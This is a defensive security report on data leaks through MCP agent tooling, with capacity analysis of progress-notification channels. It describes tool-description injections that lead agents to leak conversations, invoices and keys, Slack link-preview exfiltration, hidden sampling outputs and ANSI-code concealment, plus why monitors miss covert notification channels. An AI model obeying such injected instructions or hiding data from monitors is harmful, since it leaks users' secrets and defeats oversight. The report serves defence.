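A second post, Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history*, describes an attack that moves data the other way, from client to server. The tool description contains instructions for the model to wait for an everyday phrase and then call the tool with the whole conversation as an argument. When the phrase comes up in normal chat, the server receives everything up to that point. Waiting for a trigger makes the server harder to catch than one that asks for data on every call. Trail of Bits adds that an attacker could choose a trigger that resembles a bank account number, so that the tool runs only when there is something valuable to steal. The exfiltration was open, since the conversation was sent as readable text in a field meant for tool input. The post gives no success rate.

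Other researchers have shown the same pattern with data from a second server. *Trivial Trojans* (2025) describes a weather server that couldn't query a banking server itself but instructed the assistant to fetch the banking data and pass it on. Claude Desktop asked the user to approve each tool call, but the MCP documentation only recommends such prompts. Invariant Labs, an AI security company, connected an agent to a trusted WhatsApp server and an attacker-controlled server. In a later experiment without the attacker's server, one injected message made the agent leak the user's contacts.

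Microsoft (2026) describes how this could happen in a company. A finance team builds an agent to help with supplier invoices and connects it to a supplier database, Outlook and an outside server that checks bank details. A developer then updates the outside server, changing the tool's description but not its name or visible summary. The new description includes an instruction to collect the last thirty unpaid invoices and attach a summary of them to the agent's next request. When an analyst asks a routine question about a supplier, the agent follows the instruction. The server returns a believable answer and sends the invoice data to the attacker.

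Each step in this scenario uses a permission that somebody had granted, and an altered description takes effect without review unless the host requires fresh approval. The invoice data travels openly from client to server as an extra parameter. Microsoft presents the scenario as an attack pattern and gives no affected organisation or measured success rate, but it says observers saw the underlying techniques used in 2026 against a growing range of business agents.

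In all of these attacks, instructions in the server's text led the model to send data out through its tool calls. In a covert relay, by contrast, a server that already held a secret would hide it in an ordinary result, and the model would pass it to a second server without detecting it. *New Covert Channels in HTTP* described a similar method on the web about two decades before MCP. A web server can redirect a visitor's browser to another site and include data in the address, so two servers can communicate through visitors without their knowledge.

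A browser copies a web address exactly, but a model tends to summarise, which would probably destroy anything hidden in spacing or word choice. Data hidden in a handle is more likely to survive, because the handle only works if the model copies it exactly. The MCP maintainers recommend handles partly because the model can pass them from one tool to another. None of the demonstrations above tested whether hidden data would survive being passed on by a model.

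For now, the weakest premise is that a policy restricts how data moves between servers. Under MCP's design principles, servers shouldn't be able to see into each other, but people should be able to combine them seamlessly. A user who asks an agent to email a summary of next week's calendar wants data to pass between servers. Unless the operator has specified which flows are allowed, software has no rule to enforce when calendar data goes to a weather server, and whoever runs a malicious server has little reason to hide what it is doing. If the operator blocks such flows, the attacker has a reason to hide the data, but the model's paraphrasing may corrupt it.

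### A private channel with link previews

Operators can also misjudge where an approved tool sends data. *Security Advisory*, from the AI security blog Embrace The Red, concerns a server that Anthropic had published as an example of how to connect agents to the workplace chat service Slack. An operator could restrict this server to posting in one private channel, and might then reasonably let the agent post without asking for approval each time.

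The restriction failed because of link previews. When someone posts a link, Slack fetches the page to show a preview, and the request reaches whoever runs the linked site. In the demonstration, a user asked Claude Desktop to summarise a document that contained hidden instructions. The agent read the latest message in a different Slack channel, put it into a web address and posted the link in the permitted private channel. Slack then fetched the link, which sent the message to the researcher's web server. In a second demonstration, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, leaked a secret key from a developer's settings file.

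The data moved from client to server, then to Slack, and from there to an outside site. Anyone in the private channel could read it in the link. The final step is the closest to a covert channel in this group, because Slack makes preview requests to collect a page, not to deliver messages to the page's owner, and the operator had tried to forbid posting anywhere else. A defender's list of approved destinations is therefore incomplete unless it also covers what those destinations do automatically.

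Embrace The Red reported the flaw to Anthropic on 27 May 2025. Anthropic archived the server two days later and did not plan a fix, although people were still downloading the package more than 14,000 times a week. Two lines in the server's code can turn off previews, which stopped the leak in the researcher's test.

### Requests for input

A user's answer to a request for input goes to the server by design, so an ordinary answer is an open transfer, even if the user later regrets it. A covert transfer would need something extra, such as a reply that contains data the user cannot see.

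The Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) sets rules for the questions a server asks a user. A server must not use a form to request passwords, keys or payment credentials, but it may request names and email addresses at its discretion. The client must show which server is asking, let the user review and change an answer before sending it, and offer a clear way to decline. The rules also let a server ask again if it doesn't get the information it needs, and a tired user might eventually give in.

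How much the user sees also depends on the client's code. The Model Context Protocol's *Multi-Round-Trip Results*, part of the documentation for the official Ruby library, explains that once a developer registers a handler for a type of request, the library answers such requests automatically and repeats the original call. A handler can show the question to a person, but a carelessly written one could return a stored value, giving the server its answer without anyone reading the question.

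Sampling requests, in which a server asks the host's model to write something, are where researchers have come closest to a hidden transfer. Unit 42, the threat research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, built a malicious server with a tool that summarised code and connected it to a widely used coding assistant, which it did not name. The server sent the assistant's model a normal request for a summary with extra instructions at the end. The group tried three variations:

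- In one, the model also wrote a fictional story, adding about 1,000 words at the user's expense. The assistant showed only the summary, but the story arrived in the server's log.
- In another, the model included instructions in its reply that changed how the assistant behaved for the rest of the conversation. The researchers had it talk like a pirate.
- In the last, the model used a file-writing tool to save its reply on the user's computer, and mentioned this only inside the summary, where a user was unlikely to notice.

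The story is the most relevant result because text went from the host's model to the server with no sign of it in the user's chat. This hid the text from the user, but it wasn't a covert channel, because the text was readable and travelled in a field meant for the model's reply. Inspecting the reply at a gateway would have revealed the whole story. The text was harmless fiction, and Unit 42 mentions data theft as a possible use but didn't demonstrate it.

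The result depended on this assistant condensing tool output before displaying it, and Unit 42 notes that other hosts may show the full reply. Hosts can also fail to show text for other reasons. For example, Trail of Bits' *Deceiving users with ANSI terminal codes in MCP* (2025) demonstrates terminal codes that clear the screen.

When a server requests sampling, the model sees only the server's own prompt and any context the host adds. If the host adds none, the model can reveal little that the server doesn't already have. A sampling request can include a field asking for context from all connected servers, but the Model Context Protocol's changelog lists that option as deprecated. A user filling in a form, by contrast, knows many secrets, and a server can obtain them with a persuasively worded request.

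Elicitation has a second mode, in which the server sends a web address and the user completes the exchange in a browser. This is meant to keep passwords and payment details from passing through the client or the model. As a result, a gateway can observe the address and the user's consent but not what the user types.

This mode could also let data out of a sandboxed local server. When a user opens an address, the browser sends everything in it to the site, including anything the server has hidden there. This risk is an inference from how the mode works. The Model Context Protocol guards against part of it by forbidding servers to put sensitive information about the user in these addresses, but a malicious server would ignore that rule, so the rules for clients are more useful. The client must display the site's domain, get the user's consent before opening the address, and not fetch it in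 advance. Fetching in advance could leak data in the same way as Slack's previews. Because the client must not do this, the attacker needs the user to agree to visit an unfamiliar site, which makes the receiver's access the weakest premise for this variant.

### The state of direct evidence

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a measurement of data leaving an MCP session through progress reports, log notifications or change notices. The open leaks described above used tool arguments, links or replies to sampling requests. Researchers have studied notifications and hidden data, but rarely together.

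*Compatibility at a Cost* (2026) comes closest to describing a covert channel through change notices. It describes how a malicious server can exploit missing notices in the official Python library to pass instructions to the model without the client detecting it. However, the attack doesn't move data out of the session.

*An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) tests fifteen working methods of hiding data in text, images and audio, and measures how much information survives a set of filters. The tests cover messages that an agent sends to the outside world. A server's notifications have different fields and different readers, so the numbers don't carry over directly. *Steganography using the Extensible Messaging and Presence Protocol (XMPP)* (2013) proposes hiding data in the metadata of a chat protocol. It supports the idea that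 structured messages have room for hidden data, but doesn't show that anyone could collect such data from an agent session.

One online guide, *MCP09*, discusses covert channels in MCP by name. It lists hidden content in tool results and deliberate variation in response times as techniques, but its scenarios are fictional and it reports no measurements. It is also easy to forget about the receiver, as the guide's timing example does when the attacker recovers the secret by collecting a record of the delays from the compromised server that produced them. Someone with that much access could usually collect the secret directly.

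Researchers have had little reason to build a notification channel while models reveal whole conversations on request, so the lack of measurements doesn't show that one would fail. A direct test wouldn't be hard to set up with a real host, a server holding a known random value, and an observer who sees only what a log reader or a second server would see. The experimenter could then count how many bits of the value the observer recovers from each message, and how many messages a normal session provides.

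## Why these channels are hard to monitor

Nobody has measured a covert channel in server notifications or how well a monitor would catch one. Five indirect reasons suggest that defenders would probably miss it. Monitoring focuses on tool calls and their results. Legitimate notifications vary too much to establish a reliable baseline for normal traffic. Software libraries follow the protocol unevenly, so a protocol violation is weak evidence of bad intent. Network equipment can inspect little of the traffic, and people see less of a server's output than the model does.

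### Monitoring centres on tool calls

The usual checkpoint in an agent host comes before a tool runs. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025) describes how the host intercepts the model's request to use a tool and asks the user or a policy program to approve it. It also reports research suggesting that this approval is the main defence against harmful actions by agents, and often the only one. The approval does little about server messages, because the server sends its progress reports, log lines and results afterwards.

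*A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025) compares four hosts (Cursor, Windsurf, Claude Desktop and Cline). For each tool call, the hosts display the tool's name, parameters and result, either in full or collapsed. The comparison has no category for progress reports or log messages, which suggests that researchers expect problems elsewhere, though it doesn't prove that the hosts ignore these messages. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) lists 57 threats to MCP systems, none specific to notifications.

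*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) describes a production system that controls which servers may connect and which tools each may offer. Trail of Bits' *We built the security layer MCP always needed* (2025) announces a wrapper, a program that sits between the host and a server. It stores the tool descriptions that the user first accepted and scans descriptions for injected instructions. Both security products can keep out a bad server or a bad description, but neither is designed to find data hidden in the messages of an approved server.

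Recent changes to Claude Code show how messages outside the usual call and result can be neglected. According to Anthropic's release notes (2026), when a server asked the user to fill in a form, cloud sessions used to cancel the request without showing it. Users also didn't see requests to open a link. Anthropic added displays for both around the start of November 2026. This is only indirect evidence, because these were requests for input, not notifications, and cancelling a request is a safe way to fail.

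Leaving notifications unrecorded is largely a habit rather than a technical limit. They arrive over the same connection as results, so a developer who can record one can record the other. A defender can start with the hosts that display or store progress reports, since nobody can read data hidden in reports that a host discards. Telling which notifications carry hidden data is harder than recording them.

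### Honest notifications have no firm baseline

Monitors often look for departures from normal behaviour, which requires knowing what normal is. Each server controls how it reports progress, and Li and Gao collected 67,057 servers from six public registries. There is no reason to expect a server that searches documents to report progress at the same rhythm as one that compiles software, and a single server's rhythm also changes with its workload. This evidence comes from the protocol's rules and the variety of servers, not from measured traffic, so it is stronger evidence that notifications vary than that they are frequent.

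Covert messages would be rare among a large volume of honest ones, so even an accurate monitor could raise mostly false alarms. Suppose an organisation's agents receive a million server messages a day, ten of them covert, and a monitor flags 99% of covert messages and 0.1% of honest ones. These rates are invented, and they are optimistic for a channel that nobody has measured. The monitor would catch about ten covert messages and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so only about one alert in a hundred would be real. At five minutes per alert, investigators would need about 84 hours to review each day's alerts.

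Catching every covert message would barely raise the share of alerts that are real, because honest messages trigger the false alarms. For half of the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall a hundredfold, to about one in 100,000 honest messages.

The calculation treats every message separately, but a sensible defender would group alerts by server, which makes the workload manageable without a better detector. Suppose the million messages come evenly from 200 servers, and one server sends all ten covert messages. Each honest server would set off about five false alarms a day, while the dishonest one would set off about fifteen alarms, including false ones. If false alarms fall at random, investigators who looked only at servers with twelve or more alarms in a day would examine about one honest server a day and catch the dishonest one about 95% of the time.

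Grouping works less well if false alarms cluster on a few honest servers with unusual behaviour, which seems likely. A sender could also make itself hard to distinguish from other servers by sending one covert message a day instead of ten.

A defender could instead learn what traffic is normal for each server, but would have to revise that baseline regularly because ordinary software updates change the traffic. On 6 November 2026, for example, Anthropic added support for MCP tasks, an extension for long-running work, to the terminal version of Claude Code. When a server runs a tool call as a task, Claude Code now moves the call to the background and gives the model the result later. A monitor trained on October's intervals between calls and results could therefore flag a harmless server in November.

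### Software follows the protocol unevenly

A monitor could avoid needing a baseline by looking for broken rules, but this works only if legitimate software follows the rules. The best evidence on whether it does is *Compatibility at a Cost*, which Nanzi Yang, Weiheng Bai and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota published in March 2026.

By one count, the June 2025 revision of MCP has 275 clauses, or separate rules. Only 59 (21.5%) are unconditional requirements. Another 78 (28.4%) are required only in certain circumstances, such as when a server uses HTTP, and the remaining 138 (50.2%) are recommendations or permissions.

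The researchers then checked whether the ten official SDKs implement each clause. Their software listed each SDK's functions and the conditions under which the code calls them. A language model used this list to find the code relevant to a clause and judged whether it did what the clause describes. If the model's confidence was low, it searched again with new keywords. The 2,750 checks cost $541.87 in total and found 1,270 omissions (about 46%).

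| Library | Clauses omitted | Omissions judged exploitable | Omissions confirmed by reviewers, out of 20 sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 93 | 93 | 13 |
| TypeScript | 82 | 81 | 15 |
| Go | 80 | 80 | 18 |
| Kotlin | 147 | 147 | 18 |
| Swift | 170 | 170 | 20 |
| Java | 106 | 106 | 18 |
| C# | 98 | 96 | 17 |
| Ruby | 167 | 167 | 18 |
| Rust | 116 | 115 | 18 |
| PHP | 211 | 210 | 17 |

The PHP count is inconsistent. The study also reports 73 clauses as implemented, which would make 284 in all, and elsewhere it gives 202 omissions. The difference is too small to affect the overall findings.

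Human experts tested the software's accuracy by reviewing, for each library, 20 clauses it had marked as omitted and 20 it had marked as implemented. On average, 86% of the reported omissions were real (the precision), and the software found 87% of the real omissions in the sample (the recall). For Python, which supplies most of the study's examples, precision was only 65%.

The study attributes the omissions to library developers skipping MCP's many optional rules, but its figures don't support this explanation well. Optional and conditional clauses make up 78.5% of the rules and about 78% of the omissions, summed across libraries, so the libraries skipped unconditional requirements about as often as the other rules. One possible reason is that some rules apply to the host or the server's author, so a library may lack code for a rule it was never meant to enforce.

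#### The missing tool-change notice

Under the protocol, a server that has declared support for tool-change notices should send one when its list of tools changes. The Python library has a function for sending this notice, but the function that adds a tool never calls it. Adding a tool therefore updates the server's list without notifying the client, unless the server's author wrote extra code to send the notice. The TypeScript library sends it automatically.

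The researchers argue that a malicious server could exploit this silence to slip new instructions into a tool description. MCP's security team confirmed the report and agreed that declaring such changes is best practice for servers. But an attacker who controls a server can withhold the notice whichever library it uses, so the omission adds little to what a malicious server can already do. The more serious problem for a monitor is that if many honest servers also change their tools without notice, a missing notice is no longer suspicious.

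A client can detect the change without relying on the server. Shen and colleagues point out that MCP has no built-in way to verify that a tool is the same as when the user approved it, and they recommend storing a hash (a short fingerprint) of each approved definition. A host that compares hashes whenever it fetches the tool list would detect a changed description even if the server sent no notification.

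#### What "exploitable" means here

A second language-model procedure labeled 1,265 of the 1,270 omissions (99.6%) exploitable, meaning that the omission would let an attacker control either a message's content or when it is sent. Nearly every rule about messages restricts one or the other, so nearly every omission gets the label, and it can't help anyone decide which to fix first.

All 93 Python omissions received the label, so it must also cover the seven in the reviewed sample that turned out not to be omissions. The precision and recall figures measure how well the software found omissions, not whether anyone could exploit them. The 1,265 are best treated as leads for investigation.

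The response from maintainers is better evidence, though mostly of the omissions themselves. The researchers sent 26 reports, and maintainers acknowledged 20:

- MCP's private security channel confirmed all three reports it received.
- The Python maintainers accepted 15 of 20 and gave five of them high priority. They marked the other five as duplicates of planned work on conformance testing.
- The Go maintainers confirmed one of two, and the TypeScript maintainers confirmed the only one they received.

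The reports to library maintainers deliberately left out any method of attack, so maintainers who accepted one were agreeing only that the code was missing. One high-priority Python report does describe a plausible security problem. The client checked that a login token existed and hadn't expired, but not that the right authority had issued it. Another report was much milder, and the maintainers gave it a low priority. The library had no setting to limit pings, the messages that check whether the other side is still there.

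The study also predates the July 2026 revision, which rewrote many of the rules the study counted, including those for change notices. Its totals no longer describe the current protocol, and maintainers have had time to fix individual omissions. Implementation probably remains uneven, since most of the open servers in Decodo's November sample still used older versions. Repeating the study would cost about 20 cents per check. The maintainers are interested in using the researchers' tool for conformance tests, which could reduce the number of omissions.

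A monitor can allow for quirks that it knows about. If every server built on a certain library omits the same notice, the omission is predictable. But a monitor usually learns which library a server uses from the server itself, and a dishonest server could claim to use a library whose known quirks would explain its covert signals.

### Network tools see only part of the traffic

Many organisations watch for data theft at the edge of their network, but messages between a local server and its client never pass through a firewall there. Traffic to and from a remote server does cross the network, but it is normally encrypted, so equipment without the keys can record only addresses, sizes and times. When a server streams several messages in one response, that equipment can't reliably distinguish a progress report from part of a result.

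Decrypting the traffic solves only part of the problem. Gaire and colleagues argue that traditional firewalls can't inspect the intent behind a JSON-RPC message. Kale (2026), who builds agent systems for businesses, argues in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that the July 2026 revision makes this harder. In Kale's view, information about a task has moved out of the connection and into the handles that the model passes between tools, so a defender has to inspect every request at a gateway, not only the start of a session. Kale's main worry is that attackers could steal and reuse handles, but the point about inspection also applies to hidden data.

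Defenders do have ways to inspect this traffic. Many companies already run proxies that decrypt and inspect web traffic, and Anthropic's release notes for 6 November 2026 describe how Claude Code handles certificates behind such a proxy. For a local server, a wrapper like the one from Trail of Bits can inspect messages before they reach the host. However, mbgsec's *We built the security layer MCP always needed* (2025), a commentary that quotes the announcement at length, points out that the wrapper doesn't have full access to the conversation. It can detect that a server returned fifty records but may not have the context to tell that the user wanted one.

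Data from a local server must cross the network to reach a remote outsider, which gives network tools another chance to detect it. By then, the data may be inside a routine log upload to approved storage or the model's request to an approved server. Either would look like an expected transfer to an expected address.

### People see less than the model

A user who reads everything on the screen can still miss what a server sent. In 2025 Trail of Bits tested version 0.2.76 of Claude Code and found that it didn't filter terminal control codes out of tool descriptions and results. Programs normally use these codes to set colours or move the cursor, but a malicious server could use them to hide text from the user while the model still received it. In the demonstration, a tool returned a harmless-looking description of the user's computers with one hidden line, and the model followed that line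 by suggesting software downloads from an attacker's address.

Under this report's definition, this gap is prompt injection, although the post calls it a covert channel, because the hidden text carried an instruction to the model and no secret left the session. The same method could still make monitoring harder by keeping leaked data off the screen of a user watching for it.

Developers have fixed the problem separately in some applications. The Trail of Bits wrapper can replace the character that begins each escape code with visible letters, which makes the code harmless and shows the user that it was there. It does this automatically when a user reviews a server's configuration, but the user has to turn it on for normal use. Bagabas's *fix(tui): escape ANSI escape sequences and control characters in tool call content* made a similar change to Crush, another agent that runs in a terminal.

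The weakness also appeared in OpenClaw, an AI agent, starting with version 2026.2.13, according to *CVE-2026-35651* in OSV, a public database of software flaws. A malicious tool title could change what users saw in approval prompts and permission logs, the two places where they would look for signs of trouble. The developers fixed the flaw in version 2026.3.24.

It is less clear whether Anthropic has fixed Claude Code. Its release notes for 30 October to 10 November 2026 don't mention terminal codes, but a fix could have come any time in the preceding year and a half. Anthropic did address a related problem on 30 October. When users review recently blocked calls, Claude Code no longer lets them approve one they can't read in full, for instance because the terminal window is too short.

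Users can also choose to review fewer tool calls. The hosts that Li and Gao studied ask for approval of each call by default but offer an automatic mode that doesn't ask. Since 9 November 2026, Claude Code add-ons called mods have been able to call MCP tools without a permission prompt, even if the user's rules require one. Rules that forbid a call still apply.

Better displays would help most against hidden text. They would do little against a covert channel in progress values or pauses, because even a person who saw every number would have no reason to suspect any of them. Software that reads the raw messages doesn't depend on the display, so differences between what the screen shows and what the model receives matter mainly where a person is the only monitor.

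### What a well-placed client could check

The five premises describe monitoring as most organisations practise it. They leave out three advantages available to a defender who controls the host: MCP messages are structured, every message passes through a client, and the current rules make many notifications optional.

MCP messages are JSON, so a program can split each one into named fields, check their types and reject any field it doesn't expect. This removes crude hiding places, but the server can still hide data in its choice between valid values, since no format can show which value an honest server would have sent. Even *AgenticOS*, whose design bans raw byte streams and can restrict sensitive outputs to fixed templates, aims only to reduce covert channels to a low-bandwidth risk that operators can model and monitor.

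The client's position is a bigger advantage. Messages are already decrypted when they reach the client, and local and remote servers look much alike to it. The client knows which request each message answers, and the host can compare a server's behaviour across many sessions. This resolves most of the objections about network tools and some of those about uneven libraries. The host still has to capture or discard a local server's error stream and any HTTP comment lines separately.

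The opt-in rules of July 2026 reduce the number of messages to judge. In the base-rate example, halving the honest traffic would halve the false alarms, leaving about fifty for every covert message caught. A host can go much further by requesting no progress reports, log messages or change notices. Any that arrived would then break the rules, and the client could discard them without deciding whether they looked normal. Users would lose their progress bars, and the host would have to check for changes itself. A server could still hide data in its tool results, which the host must accept to use the tool.

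## Rate limiting and the capacity of a channel

Turning off all optional notifications removes a host's progress bars. A host that keeps the notifications can still reduce the hidden data they might carry by limiting how often they arrive and how much each one can vary. The standard measure of the remaining channel is its capacity, the most information it can carry, in bits per second or bits per call.

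### How to calculate capacity

A choice among M alternatives carries at most log₂ M bits. Log messages have eight severity levels, for example, so the level alone can carry three bits. If a server sends k messages a second, and the receiver can distinguish M versions of each, the messages carry at most k × log₂ M bits a second, plus whatever the server conveys through timing.

M depends on the receiver as well as the server. A receiver who reads whole log lines can tell a vast number of them apart, while one who sees only a count of errors can't tell one error from another.

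The information carried by timing is easier to count if a gateway releases messages in fixed slots, with at most one message in each. If there are M possible messages, an empty slot adds one more value, so each slot carries at most log₂(M + 1) bits. A notice that the tool list has changed always has the same content, so M is 1, and its presence or absence can carry one bit per slot.

In general, a channel's capacity is the limit of log₂ N(t) / t as t grows, where N(t) is the number of distinct transmissions that fit into time t. This idea comes from Claude Shannon's theory of communication, and Millen connected it to models of information flow in computers. In applying the method, Gligor assumes that the channel has no noise, no other program interferes, and the sender and receiver lose no time synchronizing. These assumptions favour the sender, so the result is an upper bound that a real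 channel would rarely reach.

In *Covert Channels*, Moskowitz and Kang (1994) call a channel "mixed" when both the response and its timing vary, and they warn that the capacity of such channels is usually hard to calculate. A progress report is a mixed channel because the server chooses both the number it reports and when to send it. Sending reports only in fixed time slots avoids most of the difficulty of calculating capacity by limiting the timing to a short list of options.

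### Why a limit on message count does little

A progress report can include a text message. English keyboards produce 95 printable characters, counting the space, so each character that the server can choose freely holds log₂ 95, or about 6.57 bits. A message of 200 such characters holds about 1,314 bits. A 256-bit encryption key fits in 39 characters, so a 200-character message can hold five.

A strict limit on the number of messages barely helps. The text of each message can hold up to 1,314 bits, so one message a minute could still carry about 22 bits a second. To cut that to one bit a second, a gateway would have to allow only one message every 22 minutes, which would make the progress bar useless. Text that has to pass for ordinary English holds much less, but a status line often includes a file name or job number, where random-looking data would not stand out.

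Removing the text doesn't solve the problem, because the Model Context Protocol allows both the progress value and the total to be floating-point numbers. Computers usually store such a number in 64 bits, so the two fields together can hold more than 100 bits. The rule that progress must increase reduces this capacity only slightly.

A count limit also doesn't restrict when reports are sent. Suppose a gateway allows six reports a minute but passes each one on immediately, and the receiver can time arrivals to a tenth of a second. Each minute then has 600 possible arrival times, and the choice of six carries about 46 bits even if the reports are otherwise identical.

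### A progress bar with a low capacity

The result is very different if a gateway limits both the values and the timing. Suppose it removes the text and the total, accepts only whole percentages from 0 to 100, and releases at most one report in each ten-second slot. A one-minute call then has six slots. In each slot the receiver gets either a percentage or nothing, and each percentage must be higher than the one before.

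To count the possible patterns, start with those that contain exactly j reports. Write C(n, j) for the number of ways to choose j things from n. The server can choose the slots for its reports in C(6, j) ways and the percentages in C(101, j) ways. The percentages have to appear in increasing order, so the server has no further choice. This gives C(6, j) × C(101, j) patterns for each j:

| Reports in the minute | Ways to choose the slots | Ways to choose the percentages | Patterns |
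|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 6 | 101 | 606 |
| 2 | 15 | 5,050 | 75,750 |
| 3 | 20 | 166,650 | 3,333,000 |
| 4 | 15 | 4,082,925 | 61,243,875 |
| 5 | 6 | 79,208,745 | 475,252,470 |
| 6 | 1 | 1,267,339,920 | 1,267,339,920 |
| Total | | | 1,807,245,622 |

The total equals C(107, 6) because each pattern corresponds to a choice of six items from a pool of 107, made up of the six slots and the 101 possible percentages. A pattern that uses j slots corresponds to choosing the 6 − j slots left empty and the j percentages that appear.

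The base-two logarithm of the total number of possible progress sequences is about 30.8, so a one-minute call can carry at most 30.8 bits, or about 0.5 bits a second. If the percentages could fall or repeat, each slot would have 102 possibilities and the call could carry 40 bits. The protocol's rule that progress must increase therefore reduces the capacity by about nine bits.

This calculation leaves out the result of the call. A result with 2,000 free characters could hold about 13,000 bits, over 400 times as much as the progress reports. Limiting progress reports is worthwhile only if the operator has also restricted the results or the receiver can't read them. For example, the receiver might have access only to a log store into which the host copies notifications but not results.

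It also assumes that the server can't choose when the call ends. If the server could finish in any of the six slots, and the gateway released the result at the end of a slot, the choice would add at most 2.6 bits. Without slots, a receiver who could time the end of the call to a tenth of a second would get up to 9.2 bits from the choice.

### The thresholds of the 1980s

Whether half a bit a second is low enough depends on what the operator is protecting, but an old US government standard gives a starting point. *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, a section of the Defense Department's criteria for evaluating secure computers, sets out three figures for systems that hold data at several levels of classification:

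- A rate above 100 bits a second is "high". Many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed, and it seemed wrong to call a computer secure if it could leak data as fast as a common device could display it.
- A maximum below 1 bit a second is acceptable in most settings, because removing every slow channel could cost a great deal.
- Wherever possible, the system should be able to audit the use of any channel that may exceed 1 bit in 10 seconds, or 0.1 bits a second.

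The progress channel's capacity falls between the last two figures, so under the guideline it would be acceptable in most settings, but an operator should be able to audit it. Its capacity is very close to that of the Unix directory channel described earlier, in which one program learns about another by trying to delete a directory. Gligor calculated 0.512 bits a second for that channel from timings on a personal computer of the period.

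A gateway can bring the rate down further by offering fewer values or longer slots. The same counting method gives these results for a one-minute call:

| Percentages allowed | Length of slot | Patterns | Bits per call | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every whole number | 10 seconds | 1,807,245,622 | 30.8 | 0.51 |
| Every whole number | 30 seconds | 5,253 | 12.4 | 0.21 |
| Multiples of 10 | 10 seconds | 12,376 | 13.6 | 0.23 |
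| Multiples of 25 | 10 seconds | 462 | 8.9 | 0.15 |
| Multiples of 25 | 30 seconds | 21 | 4.4 | 0.07 |

Only the last row is below 0.1 bits a second, and it still gives the user a rough idea of how the work is going. A tool-list notice in ten-second slots carries one bit every ten seconds, which is exactly at that threshold.

These figures are for one call at a time. Gligor notes that the capacities of channels used in parallel can be added, though the criteria didn't require evaluators to do so. If a tool server handles 200 such calls at once and the receiver can see the progress of them all, the total passes 100 bits a second, even though each call looks acceptable. A gateway therefore needs to limit the total a server sends across all users and calls, as well as what it sends in each call.

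### Short secrets and patient senders

The 1980s figures are a weak guide to the danger because a rate doesn't measure the size of the secret. Gligor says that no specific policy justified the values of 1 and 0.1 bits a second, and gives two examples to show how much a sensible limit can vary.

In one example, a system processes up to 10,000 satellite images of farmland, each of about two million bits. A channel of 10,000 bits a second, 100 times the "high" rate, would leak one image in about 200 seconds and less than 0.2% of the collection in an hour. An audit would very probably catch anyone who used the channel for an hour, and Gligor considers the threat negligible.

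In the other example, a system generates 64-bit encryption keys that last for an eight-hour login session. At 0.1 bits a second, a program could leak a key in under 11 minutes, leaving it exposed for most of the session. Gligor suggests a limit of 0.002 bits a second, so that leaking a key takes longer than the session lasts.

By the same reasoning, half a bit a second is too much for an agent that handles credentials. A 256-bit key could leak through the progress reports of nine one-minute calls. If the operator replaces the key every 30 days, the channel would have to stay below about 0.0001 bits a second, or one bit every 2.8 hours, to keep the whole key from leaking before it is replaced. The guideline's audit threshold is about a thousand times higher than that limit.

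*A Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels* makes a similar distinction between systems that a small, fixed leak can compromise and those that only a fast, continuous leak can. An agent host is often both, with a password in one file and a large customer database behind another tool. Protecting the password requires a limit on the total amount of data leaked, but a limit on the rate may be enough for the database.

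Moskowitz and Kang give an extreme example, a channel whose capacity is zero. The first bit takes one unit of time to send, and each later bit takes twice as long as the one before. The average rate approaches zero over time, yet the sender can deliver four bits without error in 15 units. They propose supplementing capacity with a "small message criterion" that accounts for how long a message is and how accurately it arrives.

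Progress reports within a single call have the same property. The server can use each percentage only once, so in an endless call it would run out of percentages, and the long-run capacity would be zero. But the first minute can carry 30.8 bits and the first ten minutes about 149, and the next call starts again from 0%. For a defender, bits per call is therefore a more useful figure than long-run capacity, and the number of calls matters as much as their length.

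Even a slow channel can make a server unsafe if the server stays in use for long enough. A steady 0.1 bits a second adds up to 8,640 bits a day, or about a kilobyte, which is enough for several passwords or a short list of names. A server that an organisation uses every day for a year could leak several hundred kilobytes. That figure assumes a perfect channel in constant use, so an actual leak would be smaller.

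### Batching, padding and budgets

*AgenticOS*, a June 2026 proposal whose designers mostly work at the Chinese technology company Tencent, combines several methods of limiting capacity. The operating system would gather an agent's outgoing requests into fixed time windows, send structured output in fixed-size blocks, and limit how often and how much each agent may send. The proposal describes an architecture without giving a window length, block size or measured leak rate, so it supports the choice of methods but not any particular claim about how well they work. Extending these methods to messages from tool servers is this report's inference.

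Batching limits how much information a sender can convey through the timing of messages. If a gateway holds messages and releases them at the end of each ten-second window, the receiver learns only which window each message fell into. This delays messages that arrive at random times by an average of five seconds. People can tolerate the delay in a progress bar because no work depends on it. The delay matters more for results, since the model usually needs one result before it can choose the next step. An agent that makes 40 calls in a row would lose more than three minutes.

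A gateway could avoid the delay by releasing results immediately, but an observer could then time the end of each call to within a fraction of a second again. One compromise is to batch results only from servers that handle secrets. Gligor describes a similar approach in operating systems, where designers add delays only to the rare errors that a channel depends on, so normal work runs at full speed. Gligor also advises making the delays adjustable so that administrators can see how each one affects performance.

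Random delay is an alternative to fixed windows. Some secure systems added random error to the clock that programs could read, and Gligor reports that this slowed one computer by only 5–6%. But such noise gives a weaker guarantee, because a sender can repeat a signal until the receiver can read it reliably. With fixed windows, the bound on capacity holds for any encoding the sender uses.

Padding limits how much information a reply's length can reveal. If a reply can have any length up to 65,536 bytes, someone who sees only the length of the encrypted reply could learn up to 16 bits from it. If the gateway pads every reply to a multiple of 4,096 bytes, only 16 lengths remain, and the length reveals at most four bits. This adds about two kilobytes to each reply on average.

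Padding works against an observer on the network, but not against someone who can read the decrypted message, because the text itself can carry far more data than its length can. The gateway must generate the padding, since padding supplied by the server would be another place to hide data.

Under a cumulative budget, the gateway adds up the bits that each server's messages could carry and stops passing on that server's optional messages when the total reaches the limit. With a budget of 128 bits a day, a server could report progress on four of the one-minute calls described above. After that, the host could show a plain spinner, which requires no information from the server.

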